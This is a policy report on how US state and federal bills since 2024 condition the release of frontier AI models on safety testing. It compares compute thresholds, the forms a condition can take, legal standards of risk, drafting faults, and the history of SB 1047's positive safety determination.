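# Clauses that bar release of frontier AI models until they are tested: their drafting and fate in US bills

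## Frontier models, their release, and how US bills change on the way to law

A deployment-conditioning clause forbids a company from releasing an AI model unless a stated safety condition is met. Since 2023, legislators in California, New York and Congress have proposed several such clauses, mostly for frontier models, those at the leading edge of what AI can do. As of December 2026, no frontier-AI statute in the United States forbids release on the ground that a model is too dangerous. California, New York and Illinois have frontier-AI laws, but these rely on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing and limiting severe risks.

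The clauses differ in what they require before release. A testing condition requires only that the developer carry out specified tests or assessments, whatever the results. A risk condition forbids release if the model's remaining risk exceeds a standard such as "unreasonable risk". Under an approval condition, the developer must wait for permission from a government body or an accredited auditor. Some bills set no condition in advance but give officials or a court blocking power, the authority to stop a release the law otherwise allows.

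The harms in question are extreme. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". Its final text, preserved in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), gave as examples mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later bills mostly use the term "catastrophic risk". The laws of California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

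### The compute threshold

Legislators need to identify frontier models before anyone has measured what those models can do, and most have settled on training compute as the criterion. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. SB 1047 also placed duties on the operators of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that minimum capacity would take about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because real training runs do not reach full capacity.

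A drafter should write "operations", not "operations per second". The abbreviation FLOPs can mean either, and even CSIS defines it as a speed, although the bills use a total.

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Developers can calculate the figure while planning a training run, so a law can impose duties before training starts, without lawmakers first agreeing on how to measure danger. The threshold also covers very few models. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, a range that the European Union's AI Act also covers. Anthropic's Mythos, whose restricted release in April 2026 led the White House to consider government review of new models, is not among the three. Epoch AI works from estimates, so a model missing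 from the list may still exceed the threshold, and a regulator will want the figure from the developer.

Most bills also set a financial threshold. SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that compute cost more than $100 million, with a lower tier for large-scale fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on additional data. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Michigan's pending HB 4668 has no compute threshold and uses only spending thresholds of $5 million on the model and $100 million on models over the previous twelve months.

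Critics of SB 1047 argued that a fixed threshold would become outdated. It might come to capture routine development and miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final text would have let a state agency set a new operations count from January 2027, but it kept the $100 million floor, so the bill still would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. The EU law can cover such models because its AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

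### From training to the release of weights

A clause can apply at any point from the start of training to the public release of copies of the model. SB 1047 imposed some duties before training began, including cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down, and others before the model was used or released.

After a model is trained, the company's own staff use it to write software or do AI research before customers have access. A clause that mentions only public release doesn't cover this internal use. SB 1047 did cover it, because the bill exempted only training, evaluation and compliance with the law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would also cover it by having government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment.

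Developers sometimes give limited access to chosen customers or partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Whether that counts as release depends on the bill's wording. SB 1047 covered commercial as well as public use, so on its face a sale to a handful of companies would have counted.

In a public release, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses that control, and anyone can download them, run copies, retrain them and remove the safeguards. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. Because a developer cannot recall published weights, any checks the law requires have to happen before publication, and SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies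 that the developer controlled.

### Who tests a model, and for what

Before a model is released, safety testers look for dangerous capabilities and for ways around its safeguards. They give the model tasks that are steps toward the harms covered by the law: a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, or a serious crime that the model could commit with little human control. All the state bills in the CSIS comparison cover these harms, and the three enacted laws also cover loss of human control over the model itself. Testers may run the tasks with the safeguards on and off, and try to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse.

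Testers also have to consider what the model could do after someone changes it. SB 1047 required the developer's testing procedure to address later modifications, including fine-tuning, access to new tools and removal of safeguards. It also required records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. These measures produce evidence about risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, and much of the argument over these clauses is about who should decide.

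Developers do much of the testing themselves, with full access to the model and a commercial interest in the results. Their practice is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

An outside evaluation differs from an audit, though people often use the two words interchangeably. An outside evaluator can repeat or extend the developer's tests, while an auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law or its own framework, and may never test the model. SB 1047 called for such audits every year. Of the three enacted state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

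The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the federal government. By mid-2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before releasing it (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation remains voluntary. CAISI has no statute of its own, but the Great American AI Act, a House draft from the same month, would give it statutory authority and funding, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Under the draft, CAISI would also license the private bodies that audit developers, according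 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### How a clause changes on the way to law

A state bill passes through committees in each house and then a vote of the full house, called the floor vote. Legislators can amend it along the way, so a quoted clause is hard to interpret without the date of the version it comes from. In California, the text that both houses pass, called the enrolled bill, goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it but cannot rewrite its policy terms. Legislators added a requirement to retain an outside evaluator to SB 53 late in the process, in July 2025, and removed it before the bill was enrolled. Newsom signed the enrolled bill in September, making California the first state with a law specifically on advanced AI systems (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*).

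In New York, a bill can also change after the legislature has passed it. The governor and the bill's sponsors often negotiate changes, with a veto as the alternative. If they agree, the governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature later makes the agreed changes through a second act, called a chapter amendment. The text that legislators first voted for may therefore never take effect. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and the final version has no such ban. The final version applies only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, but the chapter amendment also strengthened the act by adding loss of control to the risks it covers.

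In Congress, a clause often appears first in a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. One such draft was the 269-page Great American AI Act. Its Republican author, Representative Jay Obernolte, had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and LawAI, a legal research institute, says Lori Trahan joined him after the announcement of Mythos's cybersecurity capabilities. The draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans against catastrophic risk and to submit to audits, with civil penalties and injunctions for failure, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

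On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft came out, its core section on frontier oversight was introduced as a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rates that as fast for Congress on any subject. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill covers only audits, incident reports, risk-management frameworks and model cards (published summaries of a model).

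An introduced bill goes to a committee, whose members may amend it in a session called a markup and vote on whether to send it to the floor. Many bills never get that far. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in September 2026 that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on an AI safety bill, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Floor time is also scarce. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders that month to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president may veto it. Bills that have not completed this process lapse when a Congress ends. The current Congress ends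 on 3 January 2027, so the proposals of December 2026 will almost certainly have to be reintroduced.

Congress can preempt, or displace, all state law on a subject, or it can set a federal minimum that overrides only weaker state rules. Total preemption could void a state's release condition even if the federal statute contained none. The June 2026 House draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By contrast, Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main federal proposals of early December would preempt stronger state laws.

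### The main bills as of 5 December 2026

Those three are the SAFE AI Act; Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor; and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. All of them would let the government block dangerous models. Two earlier proposals also included this power. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill from July, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers the Senate negotiators' September draft. In the table, "disclosure" means that a developer must publish safety information but may release the model whatever that information contains.

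| Bill | Year | Form of condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Risk condition, with assessment before release | Vetoed September 2024 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 2025 | Risk condition as passed in June; disclosure in the final version | Signed December 2025, then changed by chapter amendment |
| SB 53 (California) | 2025 | Disclosure | In force since 1 January 2026 |
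| HB 4668 (Michigan) | 2025 | Disclosure and outside audits | Pending as of June 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | 2025 | Testing condition, through a federal evaluation programme | Introduced; not enacted |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 2026 | Disclosure and outside audits | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act (House) | 2026 | Disclosure and outside audits | Discussion draft of June; core reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act |
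| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (House) | 2026 | Disclosure and outside audits | Introduced 23 July |
| "Kill switch" bill (House) | 2026 | Blocking power | Unveiled July; not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' draft | 2026 | Duty of care, with blocking power | No agreement as of 29 September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (House) | 2026 | Independent evaluation, with blocking power | Proposed; not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | 2026 | Risk condition under federal safety standards, with government testing and blocking power | Discussion draft |
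| MONITOR Act (Senate) | 2026 | Approval condition | Introduced 3 December |

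## How to read or draft a clause that conditions release

New York legislators set a condition on release in one sentence of the RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if "doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". The sentence is short because the bill defines "large developer", "deploy", "frontier model" and "critical harm" elsewhere, but the bill does not define "unreasonable risk". Anyone who reads or drafts such a clause has to settle which models it covers, which action it bars, what the developer must show and to what standard, who decides, and what happens after a breach.

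### The choices in every clause

Bills with the same compute threshold can still count cost differently. The RAISE Act as passed counted only the final training run, priced at published cloud rates, so failed runs and what the developer actually paid did not matter. The July 2026 FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) places its framework and audit duties on developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A start-up whose only large expense was one $300 million training run would not have those duties, however capable its model.

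A drafter also has to decide who may change the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would let a new definition take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Neither bill would let a regulator quickly extend coverage to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

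These clauses usually bar a developer from "deploying" a model, and definitions of that word range from any use outside training and testing to release outside the company. A clause should also state whether a later change counts as a new deployment. For example, a developer might offer a model through an app in March and publish its weights in June. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a "substantial modification" that calls for a fresh risk assessment.

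A clause can require the developer to show something about the model's capability or about its risk. Safeguards can help the developer meet a risk standard but not a capability standard, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon still contains the knowledge. SB 1047's standard changed from capability to risk in June 2024.

Unless the law requires someone's permission, the developer decides whether to release the model, and a court reviews that decision only afterward, if someone sues. The remedy may be a fine, an order stopping the release, or both. The drafter has to choose whether the attorney general must wait for harm before seeking a remedy. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, says the August 2024 amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. The attorney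 general could still have sought an injunction.

### The four forms

The wording below is invented, and a real bill would define each term.

| Form | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Testing condition | "A developer shall not deploy a frontier model until it has completed the evaluations in Schedule A and recorded the results." |
| Risk condition | "A developer shall not deploy a frontier model if, with its safeguards in place, the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm." |
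| Approval condition | "A developer shall not deploy a frontier model until the Office has issued a certificate for that model." |
| Blocking power | "On application by the Attorney General, a court may prohibit or suspend deployment of a frontier model that poses an imminent risk of critical harm." |

A testing condition is the easiest to enforce. An official can check whether the developer ran the tests, and legislators do not have to agree on how much risk is too much. But the developer may still release a model that did badly on the tests. A fixed list of tests also becomes outdated, and Calvin notes that developers may be unable to specify tests in advance because testing is iterative.

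The wording of the duty also determines what can block release. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill bars release unless the developer participates in a federal evaluation programme and hands over code, training data or weights on request. No test result would bar release, and the ban does not expressly require the testing to be finished. But a developer that refused a request for its weights could not release even a harmless model.

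A risk condition deals directly with the danger. It needs no new agency and covers hazards that nobody has yet written a test for. But the developer judges its own model, and the law restrains the developer mainly through the threat of a later lawsuit.

Critics also object to the vagueness. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argues that the New York bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks are unreasonable, and a legal commentary on JD Supra notes that the wording leaves questions for regulation or litigation. The attorney general does choose whom to sue, but a court decides whether the risk was unreasonable, so the discretion is narrower than Reason suggests.

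An approval condition has someone other than the developer decide, before any harm occurs, whether a model can be released. It also gives the developer a clear answer. But it delays release, and an understaffed reviewing office can end up banning models by default. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), introduced by Mitt Romney and four colleagues, would have had a new office review models before deployment, with staff expert in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Such experts are scarce, so a drafter should set a deadline for the decision and specify what happens if the office misses it.

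Private auditors can shorten the queue for testing, though the developer usually pays them. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, June 2024) proposed that from 2028 developers obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before release. The committee denied that the bill created a state-sponsored licensing regime, but the practical effect on a developer without a certificate would have been much the same.

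The approver's criteria should be public. The administration reportedly declined to publish the federal review framework of August 2026, which the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues is voluntary only in name.

A blocking power does not affect ordinary releases, which makes it the least burdensome form for developers. It works only if officials learn of a danger in time and are willing to act. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the June 2026 House draft would let a developer publish its risk report when it deployed the model. An attorney general might then first read about a danger on launch day, and if the developer had published the weights, an injunction would come too late. A blocking power therefore needs a notice period before release.

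The clause also needs a carefully worded trigger. The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be imminent, but not the harm. A government lawyer could argue that a model with a dangerous capability meets it on the day training ends. A drafter could set a higher bar by writing "imminent harm".

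### One model under all four forms

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $300 million. Both figures are three times SB 1047's thresholds, so the model is covered. It can give novices real help toward making a biological weapon, but its safeguards remove nearly all of that help. On launch day, outside experts are halfway through a final evaluation, in which they spend several weeks trying to get around the safeguards. The developer plans to sell access through an app without releasing the weights.

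The testing condition in the table stops the launch if Schedule A includes the unfinished evaluation. Once the experts finish, the condition is met, even if they got the model to give the weapon instructions. A looser clause that requires the developer only to "assess" the model might not stop the launch at all, since the developer could argue that its completed tests were an assessment.

The developer has no certificate, so the approval condition stops the launch, and would do so even if the model were harmless. The statute's criteria determine whether the office could issue the certificate with one evaluation outstanding.

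Even with blocking power, the attorney general can stop the launch only by winning in court. According to Calvin, existing California law allows an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. The attorney general would have a weak case here, because the safeguards appear to work and nobody has evidence of a planned attack.

The risk condition doesn't stop the launch automatically either. It depends on the risk that remains with the safeguards on, and the unfinished evaluation is the best evidence of that risk. The developer may launch on its own judgment and defend the decision later. Its position would be much worse if it planned to publish the weights, because users could remove the safeguards. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported that committed individuals could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of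 the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A court would therefore have good reason to judge a model with published weights by its tests with the safeguards off.

### The ladder of legal standards

How strict a risk condition is depends on its legal standard. The drafts have used four phrases, roughly from strictest to most lenient: "reasonably exclude the possibility", "reasonable assurance", "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk".

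The order is only rough because the phrases measure different things. Excluding a possibility and having assurance both depend on how confident the developer is. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, while unreasonable risk concerns the model, so a careful developer can still violate a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), contained both such a ban and a duty to take reasonable care in building safeguards.

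The wording also affects who loses when there is little evidence. In a civil suit the attorney general ordinarily has to prove the breach, so missing evidence tends to help the developer if the clause bars release where there "is" an unreasonable risk. But if the clause requires the developer to have assurance, the missing evidence may itself be the breach.

"Reasonably exclude the possibility" comes from the April 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It applied to capability, so the developer had to exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for later modification. The $300 million model plainly fails, since its own tests found the capability. In that draft, failure led to further duties, not an outright ban, but the phrase would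 stop this launch if a drafter made it a condition of release.

If the tests had found no danger, the lawyers would argue about what the testers had missed. Under the April draft, a weakness in testing was foreseeable if the developer of a comparable model or the US AI Safety Institute had identified it by the release date. An attorney general would therefore search rivals' published results for a danger the developer had overlooked.

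"Reasonable assurance" replaced that phrase later in the spring, and the bill specified that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". In the invented case, the attorney general would argue that a developer can't be assured of its safeguards while the main test of them is half done. The developer would cite the definition and the results so far. The attorney general probably has the better argument, at least until the experts finish. Brookings judges that this standard was likely stricter than reasonable care but had less precedent, so developers would have found it harder to predict what a court would accept.

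"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law and means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The final SB 1047 text listed evidence for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. If the developer promised in its protocol for the $300 million model to finish the expert evaluation before launch, its defense would be weak. If the protocol didn't address the timing, each side would call witnesses to testify about what other companies do.

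That comparison makes a careless developer look normal when the whole industry tests carelessly. The final text limited this problem by making the listed factors "relevant but not conclusive".

Under an "unreasonable risk" standard, the court would probably weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the model's benefits and the burden of more precautions. Here the developer would point out that the safeguards removed nearly all of the dangerous help. The attorney general would reply that a few more weeks of testing is a small burden compared with the harm from a biological attack. The developer could well win, unless the unfinished evaluation later uncovered a serious gap.

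A drafter can define the standard instead of leaving it to the court, but the definition may lower it. The FRONTIER Act's standard for its outside assessors is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose the $300 million model would bring $3 billion in benefits and carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. A drafter who finds that result unacceptable would have to cap the risk itself, regardless of the benefits.

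Definitions of harm can weaken the ban too. Under the RAISE Act as passed, harm caused by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. The developer of the invented model would argue that a terrorist attack is a possible but not a probable consequence of its launch. To cover rare misuse, a drafter should write "foreseeable" and leave out "probable".

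### Common drafting faults

One fault is a filing deadline that falls after release. The April 2024 draft of SB 1047 let developers file their certification up to 30 days after release, and the final text kept that period for the first statement of compliance. The attorney general might not have learned of the $300 million model's unfinished evaluation until a month after the public began using it. The filing should be due a fixed number of days before release, with an update if later tests change what it reported.

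A ban can also block the testing it is meant to encourage. The June 2024 text required developers to assess a model "before using" it, but assessing a model requires using it. The final text fixed this by exempting use exclusively related to training or reasonable evaluation. In Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, deployment includes providing access outside the developer's custody, with no exception for testers, so sending the model to an independent laboratory could count as deployment. The FRONTIER Act exempts access whose "primary purpose" is development or evaluation, so a company might claim the exemption for a large public trial by describing it as an evaluation. A safer exemption would cover named evaluators working under a written agreement that bars other uses.

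Some definitions leave out internal use. The Hawley–Blumenthal and Romney bills both limit deployment to release outside the developer's custody, so the company in the invented case could let its own staff use the model for months before meeting any condition. The RAISE Act as passed covered the developer's own use, but the New York State Senate text of the amended act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers instead give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These summaries don't delay the use. To make the condition apply inside the company, a drafter should bar "use" as well as release, and exempt training and evaluation.

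The Assembly committee found several smaller faults in SB 1047 in June 2024:

- The bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably obliged them only to try. "Shall not" is clearer.
- Copies of a model were exempt from most duties, even in the original developer's hands. A company could have copied its model to other machines and escaped the law.
- Developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist.

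Cross-references need checking as well. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer refers to a compute threshold in "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered rather than lettered, and the threshold is in paragraph 12. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but the developer's lawyers could first argue for a different reading.

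## Letting the developer certify safety: SB 1047's positive safety determination, February to June 2024

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Early versions let a developer skip most of the bill's duties by certifying to the state that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in its model. The bill called that finding a positive safety determination. Legislators renamed it the limited duty exemption in April and removed it in June.

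The California Legislature's 8 April text of the bill sets out the mechanism in full in section 22603. That version had no financial threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024.

### What the developer had to rule out

The determination concerned a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable any of four kinds of harm:

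- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity.

The capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Repeating a textbook's description of a pathogen would not meet the definition, but guiding a novice through the laboratory steps the textbook leaves out might.

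This comparison could give odd results. In June the California Assembly's privacy committee gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The robot might fall outside the definition, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted the $500 million threshold removed because testers would struggle to apply it, according to an April analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Testers who see a model break into a simulated power grid can hardly tell whether a real attack would cost $400 million or $600 million.

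The developer also had to rule out that the model "may come close" to a hazardous capability, after allowing for a "reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications. The bill did not specify how large the margin should be. If making a weapon involved five difficult steps and the model could help with three, a cautious developer would decline to make the determination because fine-tuning might supply a fourth, while a bolder one would argue that two missing steps were enough margin. Neither could rely on testing the model only as shipped, because a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to elicit it.

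### Before training

Under subdivision (a), a developer had to determine, before training a new covered model, "whether it can make a positive safety determination". In doing so, it had to incorporate all "covered guidance". This included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would create, along with industry best practices and the work of standards bodies. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could tell what would qualify. Wiener replied that the definition was deliberately open-ended because the field would change. The Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed with the coalition and called the language "arguably overly vague".

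A developer could show directly that its model qualified for a positive safety determination or, as a shortcut, compare it with another model. The comparison sufficed if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a determination, and would have no greater general capability. The developer could also use a model below the compute threshold for the comparison if that model "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The bill's February text relied on benchmarks alone, so a model with lower scores but broader abilities could have qualified.

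The shortcut suited companies training models well behind the leaders. It was also strict, since a developer could not use it for a model that did better on even one benchmark, such as translation. But if one developer overlooked a dangerous capability in its model, others could wrongly clear their own models by comparison with it, and the text did not expressly cancel their determinations when the error was discovered.

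A developer that made the determination had to send the Frontier Model Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, stating the basis for the determination. The Division could issue guidance and advise the attorney general, but the text gave it no power to reject a certificate.

The perjury clause became one of the most disputed parts of the bill. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings called this a misrepresentation of the bill, because a perjury conviction in California requires a statement the person knew was false. Wiener responded that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". His point mattered most for the certificate filed before training, which could only be a prediction.

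The March amendments to the February text added an allowance for good-faith errors. A developer that made such an error stayed in compliance with subdivision (a) if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped.

Thirty days was short compared with the more than six months that OpenAI spent evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before release, according to its chief executive Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The bill also required testing after training only for models that did not yet have a determination, so a developer that had cleared its model in advance had no duty to run the tests that would reveal its error.

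Under a separate rule, a developer that relied on an "unreasonable" determination remained bound by all the duties. A determination signed before training would be judged against what others had identified by the release date, perhaps a year later. The text did not require a rival to have published its finding, so a developer could in principle be faulted for missing something it had no way of knowing.

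Subdivision (b) set out the duties of a developer that could not make the determination. Before training, it had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut the model down promptly
- implement all covered guidance
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, review it every year and give the Division a copy
- refrain from training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use a hazardous capability to cause critical harm.

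The protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm from such a model. The second option shows that the drafters expected some developers to build dangerous models and keep them under safeguards.

### After training and at release

Subdivision (c) required a developer without a determination to test the model once training was complete and see whether it could make one. If it could, most of the remaining duties no longer applied, but the developer had to send the Division its reasoning, test methods and results.

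The filing deadline was also badly worded. Developers would have had to file "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after" the start of commercial, public or widespread use, so the deadline could fall after release. The 90 days presumably ran from the determination. On that reading, a developer that made its determination on 1 March and released the model on 1 April would have had until 1 May to file. The April text also did not expressly put this later certificate under penalty of perjury.

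If the tests did not support a determination, the developer could still release the model, as the Senate Judiciary Committee confirmed in its analysis. Under subdivision (d), the developer first had to set up reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the hazardous capability, or a modified version of the model, to cause critical harm. It also had to make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible, and set requirements for anyone building on the model. Every year a senior officer had to certify compliance, describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to contain them.

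Paragraph (d)(3), the bill's risk condition, was the provision that could stop a release outright. It required the developer to "refrain from initiating the commercial, public, or widespread use" of the model if there remained an unreasonable risk that an individual could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.

Apart from the weak verb "refrain", this clause had two gaps. It covered misuse by "an individual" but left out harm the model might cause on its own, although the matching bar on training covered both. It also applied only to models without a determination, so if a developer had made a reasonable but mistaken determination, section 22603 did not bar it from releasing a dangerous model.

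The table compares the two groups of models under the April text.

| Duty | Model with a determination | Model without one |
|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown and protocol | No | Yes |
| Testing after training | Not if cleared before training | Yes |
| Safeguards before release | No | Yes |
| Bar on release at unreasonable risk | No | Yes |
| Annual certificate | No | Yes |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, for fewer kinds of incident | Yes |

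The determination was therefore an exemption from duties, not a permit. A developer could release its model without the determination, and no official had to approve the determination if the developer made one.

### The objection that nobody could certify an untrained model

The California Chamber of Commerce coalition based its catch-22 objection on its reading of subdivision (a). It argued that developers could not start training until they had made a positive safety determination, so the bill made training frontier models impossible.

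The Senate Judiciary Committee answered, correctly on the bill's wording, that the coalition had misread the duty. A developer had to determine whether it could make a positive safety determination, and it could conclude that it could not. The committee thought that most developers would be unable to make one before training, and would then put the required protections in place, train the model and test it afterward.

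Wiener's explanation of the compute threshold supports this reading. He told the committee that a model's average performance can be predicted from the compute used to train it, but that its performance on any individual task is harder to predict. Without testing, he said, nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models. A developer well behind the leaders could therefore make a sensible forecast by comparing its model with a stronger one that had already been cleared. A developer at the frontier usually could not, because designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid is an individual task, but it could still train its model under subdivision (b).

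Part of the coalition's objection was valid, though the coalition directed it at the wrong clause. Subdivision (b) forbade training if an unreasonable risk remained, so the developer had to judge the risk of a model that did not yet exist. Good security would have helped, since the risk depended partly on who could get access to the model. The protocol also had to specify in advance which tests and results would be enough to exclude a hazardous capability. For a new kind of model, the developer would have been guessing to some extent, and nobody knew how a court would treat a bad guess.

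The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9–0 on 2 April, according to LegiScan's record of its progress, *CA SB1047* (2024). But the committee was uneasy about how much the bill left to the developer, as was the Future of Life Institute, which had written that big technology companies should not grade their own homework. The committee suggested a larger role for the Frontier Model Division and the attorney general, and perhaps government or third-party audits.

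### From determination to exemption

On 16 April legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". This was more accurate, because "positive safety determination" sounded like an official finding that a model was safe. Legislators had made further changes by 5 June. The table compares the April texts with the California Legislature's June version.

| Point | 8 April | 16 April | 5 June |
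|---|---|---|---|
| Question before training | Developer "shall" consider it | Developer "may" consider it | Developer "may" consider it |
| Confidence required | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | "provide reasonable assurance" |
| Near-dangerous models | Excluded if the model "may come close" | Excluded if the model "may come close" | Developer must show it "will not come close" |
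| Certificates expressly under penalty of perjury | The one filed before training | All | All |

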